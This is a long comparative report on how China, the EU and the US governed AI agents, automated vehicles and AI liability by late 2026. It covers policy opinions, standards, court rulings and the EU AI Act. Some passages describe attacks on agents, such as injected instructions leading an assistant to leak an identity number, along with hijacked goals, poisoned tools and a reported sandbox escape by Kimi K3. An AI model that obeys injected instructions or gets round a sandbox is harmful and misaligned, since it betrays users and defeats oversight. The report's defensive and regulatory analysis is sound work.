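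The opinions discuss the user's authorisation at length but not the consent of the company whose app the agent operates. Point 22 encourages agents to carry out tasks across apps and devices, which favours the makers of phone assistants. Point 13 asks platforms and service providers to write fair rules that define each side's rights, which lets app companies set their own terms. So the dispute between ByteDance and WeChat would be about as hard to settle under the opinions as before.

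Point 11 divides agents into two tiers according to where people use them and how much effect they may have:

- In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses are allowed. They can then apply filing, testing and product recalls.
- In lower-risk fields, "such as daily entertainment and office work", companies are to assess themselves and report information, while platforms and industry bodies do most of the policing.

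Recall is new to China's AI rules. Regulators can already suspend a chatbot, but a recall suits a product that a hospital or factory has installed and that keeps running after the maker stops selling it. It is less clear how anyone would recall an agent that has been copied and modified.

An agent's tier depends on its sector, which will sometimes give odd results. An agent that answers patients' questions about opening hours works in a sensitive sector, while one with access to a company's email, contracts and accounts does office work, even though it could do far more damage. The agencies also mention "potential impacts", so they could move the office agent up a tier, but their only examples of low-risk fields suggest they would not.

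### Legal force

Some English commentary treats all this as law. Enterprise DNA's *China Just Created the World's First AI Agent Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CAC and its partners "brought into force" the opinions on 15 July 2026, with their own compliance obligations. That is when the companion measures took effect. The agencies issued the opinions on 8 May, and the full translation contains no later effective date or penalty clause. Zhao also counts the opinions among the developments of July 2026, two months after they were issued.

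The companion measures and the agent document are easy to confuse because both come from the CAC and English writers also use "agent" for the chat personas that closed on 15 July. The companion measures are a departmental rule with articles, duties and fines, while the agent document is a policy opinion and cannot create penalties. The official English account, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the agent document guidelines, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level groundwork.

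AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the guidelines as requiring developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. But the relevant passage, in point 2, is about tools that China should develop for that purpose. It appears in a chapter on the industry's technical foundations, alongside support for datasets and AI models, and companies could ignore it without breaching any obligation.

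Filing, testing and recall likewise need another legal basis, because the agencies are to apply them "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". Regulators that already have such powers, as with medical devices, can use them on an agent, but the opinions do not give these powers to regulators that lack them. Point 14 mentions disciplinary action for abuse of technology, false advertising and hiding defects, but this would come through a voluntary credit-rating scheme for the industry.

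The document still matters. Geopolitechs expects makers of financial, medical and government agents to face much stricter filing, testing and audits under rules that the agencies have yet to write.

### Binding rules that already reach an agent

Several older rules apply to an agent even though their drafters had other products in mind:

| Rule | When it reaches an agent | What it requires | What it misses |
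|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | The company behind it handles information about identifiable people | A legal ground such as consent; separate consent for sensitive data such as financial accounts | Harm that involves no personal data |
| Cybersecurity Law | The company provides it over a network | Protection against attack, logs for six months, repair of known flaws | What the agent does within its permissions |
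| Generative AI measures | It generates content for the public in mainland China | Filing or registration, lawful content, a complaints channel | Actions, and use by a company's own staff |
| Companion measures | It offers continuous emotional interaction | Limits on dependence, protection of minors | Agents with no emotional role |
| Ethics review measures | Someone develops a highly autonomous decision system with risks to safety or health | Approval by an ethics committee and a second review by experts | Most office and shopping agents |

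The Personal Information Protection Law carries the heaviest fines of the five. If the assistant sent the woman's identity number to a fake site because its maker had not protected it against injected instructions, the authorities could probably treat that as a failure to secure personal information. If the assistant bought three tickets instead of one, none of the five rules clearly covers the mistake. She could complain to the company or sue, in which case the courts would decide how to divide liability.

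The CAC also dealt with agents in its 2026 campaign against AI misuse, but for familiar offences such as missing filings and labels. The campaign shows that agents are not exempt from the content rules, but gives little indication of how officials would treat a wrong action by an agent.

### The standards under construction

TC260 did technical work on agent safety before the opinions came out. Its 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards, and in the spring it published a 90-page study. AI Safety in China reports that the study divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, then identifies 11 threats and measures against each. Most of the threats are near-term operational problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. TC260 also lists limits on an agent's scope and autonomy, and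 ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

The study proposes eight new standards and prioritises six of them for the next one to two years. A general security framework heads the six and will probably come first. Other proposals cover testing, the security of connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of agents by use. TC260's AI safety group then met in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, where more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). That agenda covered AI safety in general, so the 16 can't all be counted as agent standards.

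An interconnection standard of June 2026 deals with identity, and gives agents digital identities so that one system can recognise another. The opinions give an idea of the larger plan. The agencies want to explore registration platforms where an agent would have an identity and a statement of what it can do, and where others could look up its developer, its interface and its certificates. For the train ticket it might work like this:

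1. The company behind the assistant registers it, with its own name and a list of what the assistant can do.
2. The assistant presents its identity to the travel app, which can check who is behind it.
3. The travel app decides whether to deal with it, and may refuse an assistant with no certificate.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator can follow the identity back to a company.

Yu Rui, a researcher at a police ministry institute, argued for such a system at the October conference. Yu said that because an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, its identity must be traceable to the people, organisations or platforms behind it. This would help most in step 4, but an identity proves only whose agent acted, not that the user authorised the purchase or that nobody had hijacked the agent. Someone who modifies OpenClaw at home also has little reason to register it unless the apps it needs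 reject unregistered agents. If they do, a few large platforms could end up deciding which agents can work, which is roughly how the dispute over Doubao's phone began.

In the safety framework of September 2026, TC260 placed the risks of agents first among its application risks and gave them an appendix of their own, nine pages on risk management. For agents, TC260 divides the risks into four groups, which an organisation identifies before it grades the system and chooses safeguards to match. A guide that Xinhua's website published in June with CAICT and others contains controls for most of them:

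| Part of the agent | What can go wrong, in the framework | Controls in the June guide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, too much authority | The fewest permissions the task needs; identity checks between agents |
| Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions, drift from the task, a hijacked goal | Defences against injected instructions and doctored images |
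| Tools | Poisoned tools, false replies from a service, overload | A gateway for all tool calls; a sandbox; a person to check dangerous operations |
| Memory | False, stolen or wrongly kept memories | Separate sessions, encryption, protection against tampering |

In the ticket example, the assistant would start with permission only to use the travel app and to pay up to 300 yuan. It would treat text on web pages as information, not as instructions. The gateway would then check its payment request against the limit. A person would confirm the payment if the guide classes it as dangerous, and the guide does require human review whenever an agent moves money in a financial service. The spending limit and the confirmation work even if the model has been completely fooled, because ordinary software enforces them. The defences against injected instructions depend on recognising an attack, which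 is much less certain.

According to Xinhua, the June guide grades assistants from L1 to L5 on how well they resist attack. L1 means basic compliance, and L5 means the assistant can withstand a persistent, sophisticated attacker. Assessors read documents, check settings and try to break in. The level names, such as "autonomous" for L3 and "self-governing" for L5, suggest growing independence. Buyers could easily confuse independence with security, and they should avoid a very independent assistant with L1 defences.

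For government use, the guide recommends that data stay inside the agency's own systems and that people review the output, including for ideology. In medicine, an assistant's advice may not replace a licensed doctor's. The guide also recommends giving assistants a "trusted knowledge base" and names material from Xinhua, the state news agency, as suitable. Xinhua's website helped write the guide and sells, or may sell, such material.

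None of these documents binds a company. Wen Yuheng of CUPL told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators may still use the framework as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The testing behind the framework is also incomplete in areas that agents assembled from open-source parts depend on. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV that China still lacks regular professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

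### Industry pacts

The opinions call for associations and large companies to write their own rules on compliance, algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition. Industry pacts on agents followed in July and November 2026. Like the safety commitments of December 2024, they carry no fines. A company that advertised its compliance with a pact but ignored it might still break the law against false advertising.

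A pact could be useful for settling disputes between companies. ByteDance and Tencent need a common rule on whether an assistant may operate another company's app, and they could agree on one faster than a ministry could write it. But the signatories are also competitors, and the owners of the largest apps have the most to gain from terms that keep outside agents away. The pact would also do little to protect users, because they are not a party to it.

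### What is still missing

The most important gap is that no binding rule requires a company to give an agent only the permissions it needs, cap its spending or make it stop before an irreversible act. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts often regard fears of runaway agents as exaggerated because people can always impose hard limits, such as computing quotas, credit ceilings, access rights and an off switch. This is a good argument for such limits, but it depends on someone imposing them and on the limits working. AsiaOne reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, so the problem is not confined to American models.

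Speakers at the October conference expressed the same wish in the slogan that an agent may not set its own goals, approve its own improvements, expand its own resources or increase its own permissions. The scholars at Zhejiang University included similar limits in their unofficial draft law in November. The government is more likely to set such limits through standards. TC260's proposed classification of agents could show companies which powers suit which uses, but as a recommended standard it would not be binding. The opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Such a standard could require a person to confirm certain actions, without the need for a new statute. No draft mandatory standard for agents appears to have been published by early December 2026.

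Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours, but this duty was not designed for failures of AI agents. Its thresholds are high, such as a leak of personal data about more than a million people. An agent that wipes one student's computer falls far below them. If the same thing happened at a thousand companies, none of them would have to report it, although the cases together would be a valuable warning to regulators. TC260's 2025 emergency guide explains how to grade AI incidents but does not require anyone to report them. The opinions mention "information reporting" for the lower tier without saying what companies should report or to whom, and no separate reporting rule for agents seems to be in preparation.

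Most of China's AI rules do not apply to agents that a company uses only internally. The generative AI measures exempt them, and the opinions place ordinary office work in the self-assessment tier. The Cybersecurity Law still requires the company to protect its network, and the ethics measures may apply if it develops a highly autonomous system. A firm that buys an agent and gives it access to the payroll has no duty to test it first. TC260's proposed testing standard would give such a firm a voluntary benchmark.

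Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents are involved. If the woman's assistant negotiates with the travel company's sales agent, both could follow their instructions correctly but misunderstand each other, leaving her with a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. Yu's principle that responsibility lies with the people behind an agent does not settle which of the two companies pays. Xiao Yajun, a Huawei security manager, warned the October conference that agents may form a "super-complex system" of a kind nobody has managed before. Drafting of rules for such systems has begun. TC260's list includes standards on connections and cooperation among agents, and the opinions call for research on trusted links, compliant payments and conflict resolution. This work can establish what each agent did, which a court would need to know, but dividing the loss requires a civil liability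 rule that neither TC260 nor the CAC can write.

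## Courts, automated vehicles and robots, 2025 to 2026

Until 2026, Chinese judges decided case by case who should pay for losses caused by AI systems, using general laws such as the Civil Code. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first opinion on disputes involving AI, which has 24 articles and took effect the same day.

The opinion is a policy document, neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The court drafts formal interpretations slowly and keeps them in place for a long time, which did not suit this subject, according to *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), a post on the legal scholar Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. The drafters consulted local courts, government bodies, companies and selected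 experts, but not the general public.

### The chatbot that offered 100,000 yuan

China's first case on harm from an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, came before the opinion. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions page, it admitted the mistake and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did so, asking the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

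The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a binding promise, either for itself or as the company's agent. The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove the company was at fault. The company had displayed warnings that answers could be wrong, and it used retrieval (looking up documents before answering) to reduce errors. Liang had not proved any actual loss either.

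The ruling gives users little protection against ordinary errors, because a provider can avoid liability by warning them and following industry practice. Providers can still be liable for false statements about real people. People's Court Daily, the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, also mentions a case in which a court ruled against a provider whose AI had invented a criminal charge. The accused person in such a case cannot check what a chatbot tells others, whereas Liang could check the university's website.

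### Fault as the default

Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion applies the approach of the Hangzhou court nationwide. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the victim must prove fault. Zhao reports that the court wanted to avoid heavy liability that would discourage innovation while the industry is young. The result depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Basis of liability |
|---|---|
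| A chatbot gives wrong information | Fault |
| A chatbot defames someone or reveals private facts | Fault, normally for failing to act after a complaint |
| An AI service gives bad medical or financial advice | Fault, with a higher duty of care |
| A company mishandles personal information | Presumed fault, so the company must disprove it |
| A defect in a car or another physical AI product injures someone | No fault needed |

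Article 7 covers defamation and breaches of privacy by generated content, and adapts the Civil Code's "safe harbour" for websites that host other people's posts. If a victim sends the provider initial evidence and proof of identity, and the provider does not promptly stop generating the content, the provider is liable for the damage. Sun Haoliang, a vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, notes in Legal Daily that the victim need not supply a web address, since the content has none until the model produces it. If a user deliberately provoked the output, that user is also liable, and the provider may have to block the prompts.

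Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that Si Yanli, a deputy director of the court's research office, reasoned that providers can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every answer. That is fair, but the comparison with websites has limits, because a website can delete a post, while a model may repeat the same falsehood in other words. The victim also has to find out about a statement that the chatbot may have made only in private conversations. According to People's Court Daily, judges may still apply the Civil Code rule that makes a service liable, even without a complaint, if it knew or should have known of an obvious infringement.

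It is less clear whether greater autonomy raises a provider's duty of care. Article 3 makes a system's autonomy a factor for judges to weigh, but does not specify whether more autonomy raises or lowers the duty. Si's argument favours the provider, because a more autonomous system is harder to predict. But Article 3 also includes how far the user could foresee and control the harm, and someone who hands a task to an AI agent has very little control over how it is done. Sun reads the opinion as raising the duty for high-risk uses while keeping liability based on fault.

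When a court judges fault for an agent that buys three train tickets instead of one, the most useful factor is probably which precautions were technically possible. A spending limit is easy to add and reliable, so a judge could reasonably find a company at fault for leaving it out. The 2026 agent opinions might help a judge decide which precautions to expect.

### Open-source code and the questions left open

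Under the opinion, a court may find a person who offers a free, open-source code module not liable if they have published its functions and security risks, according to the court newspaper's summary of 8 September. In other open-source disputes, judges weigh the licence, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a programme by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defended this leniency, arguing that the developer earns nothing and cannot control what others do with the code.

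This would probably protect the programmer who published OpenClaw. It is uncertain whether a model's weights count as a "code module", but Article 2 directs courts to consider the differences between open and closed models, including how far the developer can control them. Fang Jianzhong of Hangzhou Dianzi University, writing in Guangming Daily, finds both the limits of the exemption and the standard of fault too vague to apply easily. Victims may also have no one left to sue except an anonymous user who modified the software.

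The court deliberately left open whether AI output can have copyright and whether a developer may train a model on protected works without permission. The drafters could not agree, and plan to guide judges through selected cases and an internal question-and-answer service until practice settles. Meanwhile, a developer that denies copying may have to produce its training records, according to Zhao. The court did decide that a company may generally train on personal information that is lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused. The company needs consent if the effect on that person is significant.

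### When AI counts as a product

Chinese product liability is stricter, because even a careful producer is liable for damage caused by a defect. A defect is an unreasonable danger or a failure to meet a safety standard for the product. The producer can escape liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter for systems that keep learning.

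Sun reads the opinion to mean that AI in physical form, such as an automated car, falls under these rules, while generative AI normally does not because it produces only information. To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider its purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user has.

The line between products and services is easy to apply to a robot lawnmower that runs over someone's foot. It is harder to apply when information leads to injury. A chatbot that tells a user to mix two dangerous cleaning fluids would probably still count as a service, even though the injury is physical. Medical software might face stricter liability inside a scanner than on a website, even if the model and the mistake were the same.

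### One crash, two kinds of car

Driver assistance can steer and brake, but a person must watch the road throughout, whereas an automated driving system does the driving, at least under set conditions. Engineers put the boundary between levels 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Chinese carmakers have blurred this distinction in their advertising, and the government warned them of tighter enforcement after a crash killed three students in March 2025, according to SpaceDaily.

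The Supreme People's Court partly settled liability for cars with driver assistance in February 2026, when it issued a guiding case holding that the person who switches the system on is still the driver. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes the case as a unified standard for courts nationwide. A drunk man surnamed Wang had fitted a device that defeats the car's driver monitoring, switched on driver assistance and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for 20 minutes before it stopped. Wang received one and a half months' detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

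The September opinion deals with compensation. Suppose a car hits a cyclist who did nothing wrong, and insurance leaves 1 million yuan of the loss uncovered. The software had failed to recognise the bicycle and switched itself off one second before the impact. If the car had only driver assistance and its driver was reading messages, the case would go like this:

1. The court applies the ordinary traffic rules, which make the car's side liable to a blameless cyclist.
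2. It can order the maker, seller or operator to hand over the complete event record. If a party withholds electronic evidence without good reason, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true.
3. If the record shows a defect as well as the driver's inattention, the cyclist can claim from the driver and the maker in one lawsuit.
4. The court divides the loss. If it finds the driver 60% responsible, the driver owes 600,000 yuan and the maker 400,000. If it cannot determine the shares, each owes 500,000.

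Without a provable defect, the driver would owe everything. Yicai, a business news outlet, quotes a commentary in which the opinion's drafters argue that the rule helps victims when a driver cannot pay. The rule does improve on a claim against the driver alone, but each party owes only its own share, so a cyclist hit by a driver with no money would still lose 600,000 yuan.

If the car were a driverless taxi, the traffic rules would again make the car's side liable, but there would be no driver to share the loss. Under the commentary, courts should next look at the cause. If it was a defect, the maker or seller can be liable for the full million. Otherwise the taxi operator would probably bear it. Greater autonomy clearly increases the maker's exposure here, whereas Article 3 leaves this uncertain for software.

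Level 3 cars are the hardest case, because a person may have to take over when prompted. The opinion has no rule on shared liability for automated driving. Zhang Li, law dean at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that someone in the car might still have a duty to supervise. Zhang added that the court had little experience to draw on because so few automated cars are on the road outside trials.

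### Permits and standards for vehicles

In China, automated vehicles need official permission to use public roads. Cities run trials under 2021 national rules, and Xiamen's 2026 draft rules set out how a company can move from one type of trial to another. In a road test, the company checks the automated functions on designated roads. In "demonstration use", it carries people or goods as a pilot, and in "demonstration operation", it does so as a transport business. The city's industry, transport and police departments jointly supervise the trials.

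In December 2025 the MIIT approved the first two level 3 car models for use on public roads. A Changan model could drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and a BAIC Arcfox model could do so on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. The approvals let only designated operators use the automated driving, not private buyers.

National Business Daily reports that GB 47955-2026, a mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems, was published in June 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In early August, Yicai reported that the first mandatory standard for systems at levels 3 and 4 had been published.

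A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the Standing Committee for a first reading on 25 August 2026, has a chapter on automated vehicles. If an automated car breaks a traffic rule while its system is driving, the authorities would penalise the manufacturer or importer. If the system is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules for drivers would apply. Manufacturers would have to truthfully state the conditions in which the system can operate. These clauses cover traffic penalties, so they would not by themselves settle who compensates crash victims.

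### Robots, and why cars face stricter rules

Humanoid robots have far fewer rules. The MIIT issued guiding opinions in November 2023 to build up the industry, and in July 2024 industry bodies published voluntary governance guidelines in Shanghai. In February 2026 a technical committee under the MIIT released a plan for a system of standards, one part of which covers safety and ethics. As of early December 2026, China appears to have no binding rule specific to humanoid robots, though ordinary product safety law applies to them.

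| | Automated car | Humanoid robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official permission before use | Yes, for named models, roads and operators | No special permit | Filing or registration if it generates content for the public |
| Mandatory technical standard | Yes, being phased in | None specific to humanoids | None specific to agents |
| Limits on where or how it acts | Set roads, speeds and conditions | None specific to humanoids | None binding |
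| Usual basis of liability | Defect, without fault | Defect, without fault | Fault |

Physical danger explains much of the difference. A car can kill within a second, and the victim is often someone who never agreed to use it. Regulators also learn of the harm quickly because it is visible, whereas a company may never disclose that an AI agent deleted its files.

The state also already had the tools to regulate cars. It approved vehicle models, registered cars, licensed drivers and investigated crashes long before any car could drive itself, so officials could add automated systems to existing checks. They can specify the roads and speeds allowed for a car, but nobody has an equally simple way to describe every website and account that an AI agent might use. Humanoid robots support this explanation. They can also injure people, but no comparable licensing system existed for them, and their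 rules are much looser than they would be if physical danger alone decided the matter.

Neither reason justifies leaving agents without binding limits, because a spending cap is easier to test than a car's ability to recognise a bicycle.

### Liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It covers AI systems placed on the market after that date, whether built into a device or supplied over the internet. Victims need not prove fault. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally.

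If an agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim under the EU directive by showing that the agent was defective. In China the family would probably have to prove that the agent's provider was at fault. European courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it does not. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the courts can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

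The cyclist would also be better off under the directive, since a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party, such as the driver, was also at fault. The carmaker would owe the full million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law.

Liang would still lose, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It also excludes information as such, so lawyers can argue whether a chatbot's false answer is a software defect or only bad information. Like the Chinese opinion, the directive exempts free open-source software if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

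In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses a job or a loan through a faulty AI decision must therefore rely largely on national liability law, under which fault and causation can be difficult to prove. China has a single national default rule for such claims, but it is no easier for victims.

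### Lawsuits and vehicle rules in the United States

Liability in the United States depends mainly on state law and juries. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked away to find a dropped phone when the car hit a parked vehicle and killed a young woman standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

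The division is similar to step 4 of the Chinese crash. Chinese courts can also award punitive damages when a producer knowingly sells a defective product and causes death or serious injury, but an award on that scale would be very surprising.

Courts differ on whether software is a product. The judge who let most of the lawsuit against Character.AI proceed in 2025 was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Zhao notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. Chinese law gives victims no comparable prospect of a jury verdict, but it offers companies a more predictable standard.

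China and the United States have reached similar results on hallucinations. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 against a radio host who had sued over a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused him of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation, and the host could not show negligence or damage. Under China's Article 7, he could at least have demanded that OpenAI stop repeating the accusation.

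American vehicle rules rely less on approval before sale. Carmakers certify their own models as meeting federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator can investigate, seek a recall and require reports of crashes involving automated systems. States decide who may operate on their roads. California requires permits for driverless testing and for commercial service, and since July 2026 its police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. China's draft traffic law would apply much the same principle nationwide.

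## The EU regime in December 2026

The EU already has the kind of general AI statute that China is still preparing. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, but its duties start on different dates. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the longest part of the Act, until December 2027 and August 2028.

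### Uses and models

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mostly by what people use them for:

| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, "nudification" apps | Ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on loans | Duties before and after sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and labelling |
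| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most office tools | No specific duties |

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Most duties in the other tiers fall on the provider, which the Act defines as the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Deployers, such as employers that use the system, have fewer duties.

Legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, while negotiating the Act. The chapter's duties depend on what a model can do, regardless of how people use it. A chatbot can therefore be lightly regulated even if the model it runs on is heavily regulated. China has no separate rules for models, because its rules apply to services offered to the public.

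### What applies and what has to wait

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure and labelling duties; enforcement, including fines for model providers |
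| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The legislators gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. As for the authorities, Yicai reports that only eight member states had told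 the Commission about their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after 2027. If a company sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may help makers of X-ray software more than makers of AI agents, who are likely to redesign their products often.

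Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. The criticism of the amendment is mostly right about the core duties, which will be nearly the same in 2027 as they would have been in 2026. But the amendment also moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own safety law, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and let mid-sized firms use the simpler paperwork already open to small ones. Legislators reply to the broader criticism by arguing that the duties deal with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, which product law does not cover.

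The delay also leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. A company can now sell a program that rejects job applicants without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties, although EU data protection and discrimination law still apply.

### The duties for a high-risk system

Suppose a Danish firm sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails the rejections. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 the firm would have to do the following:

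1. It identifies the risks to applicants, reduces them and tests the agent before sale, and repeats the exercise for as long as the product is in use (Article 9).
2. It checks that the training and test data are suitable and looks for bias (Article 10). The Act lets it use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions, and the amendment extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems.
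3. It writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logging, so that someone can later reconstruct what the agent did (Articles 11 and 12).
4. It designs the agent so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop it (Article 14).
5. It makes the agent accurate enough for the job and hard to attack (Article 15).
6. It carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, and enters the agent in an EU database.
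7. After sale it monitors the agent and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

The employer that uses the agent must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved.

The firm may do the step 6 assessment itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. The Act's high-risk regime is therefore less like a licence than it sounds, and a company that assesses its own product too leniently may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. But the maximum fine is much higher than in China, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

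A provider can also decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk category if the system does only a minor task, such as sorting files into folders, and poses no significant risk. The provider must document that decision and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify, so the Danish firm could not use this exemption.

### The most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. According to a question-and-answer document from the European Commission, providers of those models must also:

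- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity.

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations (ten million billion billion). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due before release.

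Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds, for the main training of its V3 model (cited in Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Each chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At a third of that speed, the total comes to about 3 × 10^24 calculations, well below the EU's compute threshold, yet V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, but it has to take the initiative.

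The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 fills in the detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code report on each model with systemic risk to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before release. They don't need the office's approval to release the model, whereas the CAC in practice requires approval for chatbots. TC260's safety framework names most of the same risks but is not binding.

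OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the code's first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the first list contained no Chinese company. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The code also gives weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but according to the European Parliament note, following the code creates no such presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

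Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the code's third draft because it made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code partly addresses their objection by requiring companies to consider such risks when they look for systemic ones, but only the four named risks always require a full assessment.

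### The AI Office since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on model providers. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order changes or have the model taken off the market (Article 93), and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Under European Union rules on evaluations, it can get access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model, at every level available to the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

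The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Pisonero Hernández counts 40 of its 140 staff as working on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July amendment entitles the office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU budget.

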